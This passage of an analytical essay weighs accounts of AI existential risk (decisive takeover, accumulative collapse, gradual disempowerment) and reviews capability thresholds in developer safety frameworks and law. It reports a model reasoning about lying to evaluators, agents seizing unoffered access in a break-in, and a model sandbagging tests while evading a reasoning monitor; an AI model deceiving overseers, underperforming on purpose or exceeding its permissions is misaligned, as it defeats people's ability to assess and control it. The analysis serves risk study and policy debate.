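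MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. The experiment is evidence that a model can behave this way, but because the researchers supplied the instructions, it is much weaker evidence that a model would do so on its own.

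The last premise is that a large lead gives decisive power. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence, at minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans and so do nearly two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but still expects it to defeat humanity as surely as a modern army would defeat an 11th-century one.

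This premise depends on how quickly the lead appears. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objects that MIRI relies on a very fast transition, and that three years with near-human AGIs would make it much harder to judge whether a takeover is likely. People could use those years to have the AGIs work on safety, although MIRI distrusts plans that rely on AIs whose goals might be wrong.

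### Six conditions that must hold together

Barrett and Baum use a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of events could cause an accident. The catastrophe at the top of the tree occurs only if a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage and then acts unsafely. Each of these two events requires three conditions, so all six must hold.

| Condition for catastrophe | What would prevent it |
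|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | It is physically impossible or beyond human ability |
| Somebody builds an AI that can start the process | Review boards or funders stop the dangerous projects |
| Containment fails | Developers confine the AI, other AIs restrain it, or enhanced humans keep up with it |
| Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail | Developers find a method that works |
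| The AI does not make its own goals safe | It becomes cooperative as it grows more intelligent |
| Nothing deters the superintelligence | It holds back because acting would be against its interests |

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities to the six conditions because too little is known. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding when the ones above it held, the chance of all six holding would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance for each, it would be below 2 per cent. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. For this tree to give such a figure, the six conditional probabilities would have to average more than 98 per cent.

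That requirement is demanding, but a long list of conditions can make a danger look smaller than it is. One reason is that the conditions are related. Bostrom argues, for example, that nobody could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, so the last condition almost follows from the failure of containment. Another reason is that most of the conditions can come about in several ways. Barrett and Baum list AGI, a computer emulation of a human brain and an AI that specializes in AI research as possible starting points for self-improvement, so preventing only AGI would leave the other two open.

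The tree also shows a possible drawback to the delay McAleese argues for. Barrett and Baum report that an earlier start might make self-improvement slower and easier to contain, because the available hardware would be less powerful. Delay could therefore make containment harder, even if it gave researchers more time to find safe goals.

### Capability and power

The decisive account reasons from what an AI can do to what it controls. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often confuse the two when discussing AGI. Capability is a property of the AI itself, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is its ability to change its surroundings and depends on the access people give it. A program that could run a country's electricity grid better than any engineer would have no power over the grid if it could only print advice.

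Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes "powerful AI", he includes both capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. People can build an AI with the capabilities and withhold the permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will usually have good business reasons to keep AI under human oversight, as they have had with self-driving cars, and that regulation should strengthen those reasons where necessary. If they are right, AI will stay contained because people will never give it control.

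MIRI replies that an AI buried underground without a network connection would be harmless, but also useless. Companies build AI to affect the world, so they give it the access it needs.

Competition makes that access harder to withhold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against companies that give AI more control, and that states face similar pressure from rival states. For example, suppose ten freight companies use the same AI to negotiate contracts, and nine require a manager to approve each contract, which takes a day. The tenth lets the AI sign immediately and wins all the urgent orders, so the others must drop the rule or lose business. The whole industry can end up without human approval even though no company chose that outcome.

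People can also give up power while keeping the formal right to decide. A manager who has to decide whether to approve each of 1,000 contracts in an eight-hour day has under 30 seconds for each. The manager could refuse any of them but has no time to find out which ones to refuse.

Deception further weakens people's control over how much access an AI gets, because they decide partly by watching how it behaves. If the treacherous turn is possible, a dangerous AI would earn the same trust as a safe one. An AI may also take access that nobody offered, as the agents did in the July break-in.

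The distinction between capability and power is still a sound objection to judging danger by stage, since the stages measure only capability. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a point that oversight of self-driving cars has survived strong competition. But a car crash is visible, and the law can hold someone liable for it. Companies have a weaker incentive to prevent a harm that appears only after years of good results, or one that falls on everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss arms races and deceptive AI at greater length in another essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

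### Kasirzadeh's accumulative account

In the accumulative account, catastrophe can build up without any single AI outwitting humanity. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible. She uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a large system affect one another. A disturbance in one part can spread to others, grow as they react, and push the whole system past a threshold. For example, a small trading error can set off automated responses across a financial market.

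Disturbances in the economy, politics and the military can also strengthen each other. For example, if a government uses AI to watch its citizens, some resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. This cycle weakens democratic institutions, which makes further abuses harder to stop.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids and communications, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance is so widespread that people censor themselves.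 Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that attempts to restore order fail. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

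The cyberattack is only the trigger. A healthier society might have restored the power, prosecuted the attackers and recovered. The outcome can't be blamed on the attack, unemployment or propaganda alone.

The scenario contains no superintelligence, but not all of its systems are narrow. Too few new jobs have replaced the lost ones because AI maintains and optimises itself and even does its own creative development. Those abilities are close to what many people mean by AGI. The scenario therefore counts more directly against the claim that existential catastrophe requires superintelligence than against the claim that narrow AI is safe.

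A more modest version of the idea does apply to existing systems. Kasirzadeh cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), who treat current and near-term AI as a potential existential risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe from another source more likely. Suppose nuclear war has a 2 per cent chance of permanently destroying civilisation this century, and AI raises this to 3 per cent by spreading false information during crises. AI would then have added one percentage point of existential risk, even though the direct cause of the catastrophe would be nuclear war. This is easier to believe than the whole MISTER scenario because it requires AI to worsen only one existing danger.

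Grey and Segerie have also adopted the terms "decisive" and "accumulative" to classify systemic risks. Their accumulative group includes mass unemployment, concentration of power, enfeeblement, the erosion of shared knowledge and the permanent fixing of one set of values.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control without a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Businesses produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work. If AI does that work instead, businesses have less reason to produce what people want.

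Governments depend on people too. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them, whereas a state funded by oil revenue can ignore them more easily. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to attack a crowd. A government with automated security forces and income from AI companies would be free of both constraints.

The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could move the problem rather than solve it. People would depend on the state for their income when it no longer needed their taxes. Similarly, a government could regulate AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, but it would then have more control over what they read and watch.

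The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live comfortably, but AI systems make most of the important decisions and elections change little. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to extinction.

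No AI has to seek power or deceive anybody in this process. Each could do exactly what its owner asks, so giving every AI good instructions would not be enough to prevent the catastrophe. But the process requires AI that can replace people in almost all cognitive work, which is AGI by most definitions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore describe an existential catastrophe at the AGI stage, the middle row of the three-stage table, where recovery is supposed to be probable.

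### Very bad or existential?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection to the MISTER scenario that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The scenario is a plausible route to global catastrophe but a much more speculative one to existential catastrophe, because survivors could rebuild over centuries and it doesn't explain what would stop them.

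Kulveit and colleagues better explain why the catastrophe could be permanent. If automated security forces can predict and suppress unrest, people lose revolution as a last resort. The result would resemble a permanent dictatorship, though possibly with no single person in charge.

Whether relative disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. Barrett and Baum's model assumes that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, although they call this assumption contestable. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall. The loss would be hard to call drastic if AI-run institutions used the future about as well as people would have. But if they devoted nearly all resources to projects that meant nothing to anybody, the comfort of people alive at the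 time would do little to make up for the loss.

### Whether societies would correct course

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group underestimate resistance. Feedback in their accounts always makes the danger worse, he says, as if no one would seriously oppose the slide towards disaster. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters recently went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

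His criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but expect AI to make it less effective. Still, neither account explains in detail why harm would keep outpacing recovery.

A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Let a healthy society have a capacity of 100 to absorb shocks. Harms from AI remove 6 points a year, and repairs restore a fraction *k* of whatever is missing. The shortfall stops growing when repair equals damage, which happens at

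6 / *k*.

If society repairs 20 per cent of the shortfall each year, the shortfall settles at 30, leaving a capacity of 70. If it repairs 10 per cent, the remaining capacity is 40. A shock of size 50 would ruin the second society but not the first, although AI does the same damage every year in both. Kasirzadeh expects society's ability to correct itself to shrink as harms accumulate, while Jedlička expects threatened people to organise and increase it.

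Each side has some historical support. Societies have often adapted to new technology, but by Jedlička's own account the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Resistance may also become harder just when people see the need for it. Strikes work because employers need their workers, and once AI can replace those workers, employers no longer have to negotiate.

Conflict can also be dangerous in itself. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of transformative AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Such reactions could prevent a catastrophe, but they could also lead to revolution, repression or war before the expected AI exists. The arms race that Gubrud feared in 1997 would be a military example.

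### What would count as evidence

Accumulating harms are hard to measure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains that they can develop through repeated use without any one event clearly violating a safety requirement. Its scenario is meant as an illustration rather than evidence, and the same caution applies to MISTER. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to build simulations, monitor how incidents interact, and look for signs that a threshold is near.

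She also sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that the two are equally likely. MISTER also requires a combination of several harmful trends, a successful attack on three continents, and a failure to recover. Anyone who doubts the decisive account because of its six conditions should apply the same standard to MISTER.

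Recovery times could partly test the accumulative hypothesis. It would gain support if AI-related harms made societies take longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size, and lose some support if recovery became faster as AI spread.

The disempowerment argument is easier to test because it implies an order of events. Labour's share of the economy should fall, and governments should then become less responsive to citizens. If that share fell from 60 to 30 per cent and citizens could still remove governments, change laws and redirect spending, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Even if the early steps happened, that would not prove that the last one was irreversible.

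The decisive account has a different problem, which is that a safe AI and a patient deceptive one could behave identically. AIs should deceive clumsily before they can deceive well, so clumsy attempts are some evidence for the account. If researchers saw no such attempts as systems became more capable, that would be some evidence against it, but only as long as they had good reason to think they would notice them.

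### Severity and timing under each account

| Account | AI required | Existential outcome | Last chance to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | A superintelligence with harmful goals | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Before it gains a decisive advantage |
| Accumulative collapse | Many systems, none of them superintelligent | A collapse from which humanity never recovers | Before society becomes too weak to absorb a major shock |
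| Gradual disempowerment | AI that can replace people in almost all cognitive work | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction | While economies and states still depend on people |

The decisive account supports the severity claim, because it holds that an existential catastrophe requires superintelligence. It also supports the timing claim if "danger" means the moment when people could die. But it doesn't support waiting for superintelligence before acting. MIRI thinks developers would have to get a superintelligence's goals right on the first critical try, and it wants governments to prepare an "off switch" for advanced AI development well before then.

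If either of the other accounts is correct, systems below superintelligence could help to cause an existential catastrophe, so the severity claim is false. The timing claim is also false, and no forecast of AGI or ASI can provide a better date. In the numerical model, the danger depends on when repair falls too far behind damage, which could happen years before a shock reveals it. Gradual disempowerment might have no visible shock.

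The decisive and accumulative accounts can also both be true. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with a network of bodies that monitor accumulating harms in each sector. The two tasks are connected, because containing a dangerous AI requires competent regulators, cooperative governments and a public that believes warnings, and the harms in the MISTER scenario would weaken all three. If those harms raised the chance that containment fails from 40 to 60 per cent, while the AI and the other five conditions in the fault tree stayed the same, the risk of a decisive catastrophe would rise by half.

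## Capability thresholds and stage names in safety frameworks and law

For the most serious dangers, the leading AI developers use capability thresholds to decide how carefully to handle a model. Each threshold is a defined dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, that triggers safeguards regardless of the stage the system is said to have reached. Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to check, such as computing power or company size. Others still base their texts on a stage name, including campaigners against superintelligence and, since September 2026, the White House.

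### From a route to harm to a safeguard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Nvidia, and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

OpenAI's threshold for biology shows how the method works. The company starts from a route to severe harm, in this case a person without expertise creating a known biological threat, and asks what prevents this today. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI identifies the barrier as laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that experts seldom write down. It therefore defines the dangerous ability as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It then tests whether a model has this ability, for instance by asking it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures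 and comparing its answers with those of experts. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must apply safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests and protecting the model from theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A society could recover from harm on that scale, so the framework can require action well before human survival is at stake.

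The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and also while developing a Critical one, because a Critical model could do serious damage from inside the company.

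Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, it published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* and added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The new version treats misaligned AI and automated AI research as one domain of risk. This makes sense because an AI with harmful goals could do more damage if it also designed its successors.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), novel ones (CB-2), and automated AI research. It also provides for regular Risk Reports, with rules for outside reviewers. Earlier versions arranged safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels, a single scale that somewhat resembled the three stages. The current version covers those levels in an appendix.

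### The profiles of Astra and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI gives a model this rating if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

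To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. They supervised the model for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

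An outside company, Irregular, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's without knowing exactly what each team counted as hardened. Given OpenAI's results, the higher rating was the prudent choice.

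In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical. Astra exceeded the pass mark on three of the four tests for High, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments, where it scored 56 per cent against an expert benchmark of 31. On another test, it answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the mark of 80, but scored 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies could change it. One reason for this caution is that the 2025 trial with beginners didn't establish that good answers from a chatbot lead to good laboratory work.

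To be rated Critical in this area, a model would have to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Astra failed all four current tests. In one, it had to predict how a virus that infects bacteria would mutate, and could use specialised biological models, including some from the Evo family. That test begins to address the worry that a general chatbot could operate a genome language model for its user, although predicting natural mutations is a different task from designing a pathogen.

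Astra is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra solved 78 per cent of a set of real research bugs that had taken OpenAI's staff hours or days to fix, but this was still below the threshold.

Anthropic's ratings of Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, are similarly uneven. In July 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also found that Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and had not sped up AI progress enough to cross the threshold for automated research.

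| Model | Ability | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Can attack many well-protected systems without human guidance |
| GPT-6 Astra | Biology and chemistry | High, not Critical | May help novices create known threats |
| GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | Below High | Less help than a mid-career engineer for every researcher |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1, not CB-2 | May help with known weapons, but not novel ones |
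| Claude Opus 5 | Automated AI research | Threshold not crossed | Cannot replace Anthropic's researchers |

Reducing either profile to one stage would lose important information. Someone might expect Astra to automate AI research soon if they knew only its cybersecurity rating, or let it run unsupervised on a company's network if they knew only its self-improvement rating.

Thresholds also let OpenAI act quickly. After only a few days of new results, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It then encrypted copies of the model, required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and paused work that did not meet the new standard.

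### Three abilities in place of AGI

OpenAI's three categories largely match the capabilities that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments watch for: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research and development.

They chose these abilities because each could threaten national security by itself. A terrorist could use an AI skilled at hacking to attack a power grid, which previously took the resources of a great power. A model with expert knowledge of viruses could help someone without training make a biological weapon. Fully automated AI research could improve AI faster than people could improve the safeguards, or give one state a large enough lead to dominate its rivals.

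The reason given for dropping the term "AGI" is that abilities don't all arrive together. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". An AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. If a government waited for AGI before acting, and its definition of AGI included physical tasks, an AI that could bring down the electricity supply might not count because it couldn't do those tasks.

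They reserve "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks, and consider other milestones much vaguer. "Vastly" and "virtually all" are also vague, but fewer people would argue over such a system, because even its weakest skills would be far above ours. A stronger reason to keep the word is that it describes what they want states to approach slowly and under joint supervision, if at all. For current policy, they use the three abilities as tests.

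The three abilities also call for different responses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose countering terrorists by controlling AI chips, protecting the most dangerous models and checking users. They add that a company can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, so the company needs to test for dangerous abilities first. They expect great powers to deter one another through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

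Thresholds are hardest to use for deterrence. A company can test its own model, but a foreign government would have to judge from outside whether a rival was about to automate AI research. If it guessed wrong, it could sabotage a harmless project and start a conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend clear warnings before escalation and more transparency about data centres, which would reduce this danger if rivals agreed to them.

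### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a more general test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that people should judge autonomy, generality and intelligence together, because the danger is greatest when a system is strong in all three. Such a system could replace people across many roles and act without them. He wants developers to keep building powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties, and to stop before they combine all three.

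An early chatbot, for example, was general but did nothing until somebody typed a question. Making it able to pursue projects for days might barely change its exam scores but would bring it much closer to the dangerous combination.

Aguirre's test explains the July break-in better than the three stages do, because the agents' persistence mattered as well as their skill. The test is more useful for assessing loss of control, where a system's freedom to act is part of the problem, than for assessing deliberate misuse. A program that designs viruses can be narrow and entirely passive, so a biological threshold works better for that danger.

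### Laws that use computing power and company size

Legislators need a threshold that outsiders can check. The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's capabilities, and a company can estimate it before training begins. If a law applied only to models with "expert-level virology capabilities", a company could argue in court about which experts and which tests should count.

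The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can contest the presumption for a model above it. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

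New York's RAISE Act places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois SB 315 also bases its duties on scale rather than a stage of AI.

These triggers are only proxies for danger. Suppose training a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ calculations this year, and engineers then find a way to train an equally capable one with a third as many. The new model needs about 0.7 × 10²⁵ and falls below the EU's threshold, although it is just as dangerous. A genome language model could avoid the EU's general-purpose rules however much computing power it used, because it performs only a narrow range of tasks. Revenue is an even weaker proxy. It mainly indicates which companies can afford to comply, and a small firm with a dangerous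 model might have to disclose less to the public than a large firm with a harmless one.

Still, a rough threshold can be useful if it only decides who must test. The EU uses computing power to select models for examination, which can then cover what each model does. It would be a much bigger mistake for a government to use computing power to decide which models are safe.

### Texts that name superintelligence

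In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal with no legal force. It calls for a ban on developing AI at one named stage, superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition.

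A stage name like "superintelligence" suits an appeal, because signatories can agree on what they want to avoid without agreeing on how close it is. A law that used the same threshold would take effect too late, because inspectors could show that a system outperformed everyone at nearly everything only after somebody had built it. To enforce the Statement, a government would have to choose an earlier trigger, such as computing power or the ability to automate AI research.

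The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, uses the name very differently. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names as signatories the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

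The one-page accord asks companies for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

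Despite its title, the accord is mostly about particular abilities, and it applies to today's models. But it sets no level of ability at which a company must stop or add a safeguard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if those controls are inadequate.

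The accord is voluntary but could become the basis for a law. Over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to a passage quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Axios reporter Basu (2026) summarizes the terms less hopefully in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

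On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order he signed in June was still titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) includes its text. The September order gives officials 60 days, until November 28, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence.

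The government thus adopted the term "super intelligence" before defining it. If the term now covers everything "artificial intelligence" did, it includes narrow systems such as spam filters and no longer distinguishes the highest stage from the lowest. A narrow federal definition might restore the distinction, but officials would then need another term for less capable systems. Someone who reads the Statement with the government's current usage in mind could mistake it for a call to ban all AI.

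### Where thresholds can fail

Thresholds avoid the argument over stages, but someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed one, and that is usually the company that built it and hopes to sell it. OpenAI chose Astra's tests, set the pass marks and made the final decision. For three of the four tests for Critical ability in biology, it set provisional pass marks using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's latest update, similarly objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

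OpenAI chose the rating that required it to do more, which is some evidence of good faith, but a Critical rating is also an advertisement for a model's skill. Outside testers make such decisions easier to check. For Astra, they included Irregular, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute. They could report disappointing or alarming results but didn't determine the rating, and the institute says limited time restricted the depth of its work.

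Crossing a threshold may also matter less than people expect, because companies can change the consequences. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical abilities. When Astra approached that level in August 2026, the company was still working out important safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. It would have been safer to design and test these measures before any model needed them.

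Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development in version 3.0 of its policy, introduced on February 24 (Anthropic, 2026). The company had previously pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

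A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the condition removes the commitment when competition is closest. If three companies are level and each will pause only when it is clearly ahead, none will pause, even if all three consider their models dangerous. A more accurate threshold would not solve this problem, but a rule binding all three companies would.

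Tests can miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better instructions, more time or different software could reveal more. Astra could use up to 64 subagents in OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests, but about 1,200 agents communicated during the July break-in. A rating based on the smaller group may not reflect what the larger one could do. The models in that incident were also below Critical, the highest threshold, so a company can't assume that a model below that level is harmless.

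A model might also hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. If the threshold had been 75 per cent, Astra would have appeared to be below it. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its sandbagged answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

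OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, so this doesn't show that it sandbags by choice. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a covert attempt. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Testers can partly compensate by using versions of the model trained to be as helpful as possible and by looking at its performance on ordinary work, where there is less reason to sandbag.

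Finally, thresholds are designed for harms traceable to a particular ability. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules for its models and investigations into misuse, and none of the framework's three categories covers unemployment or dependence on AI. Yet these are the kinds of harm that matter on the accumulative account of existential risk. Suppose 50 models each automate 1 per cent of the work that gives citizens bargaining power with their employers and governments. Testing any one model would reveal little cause for concern, but together the models would have automated half of that work.
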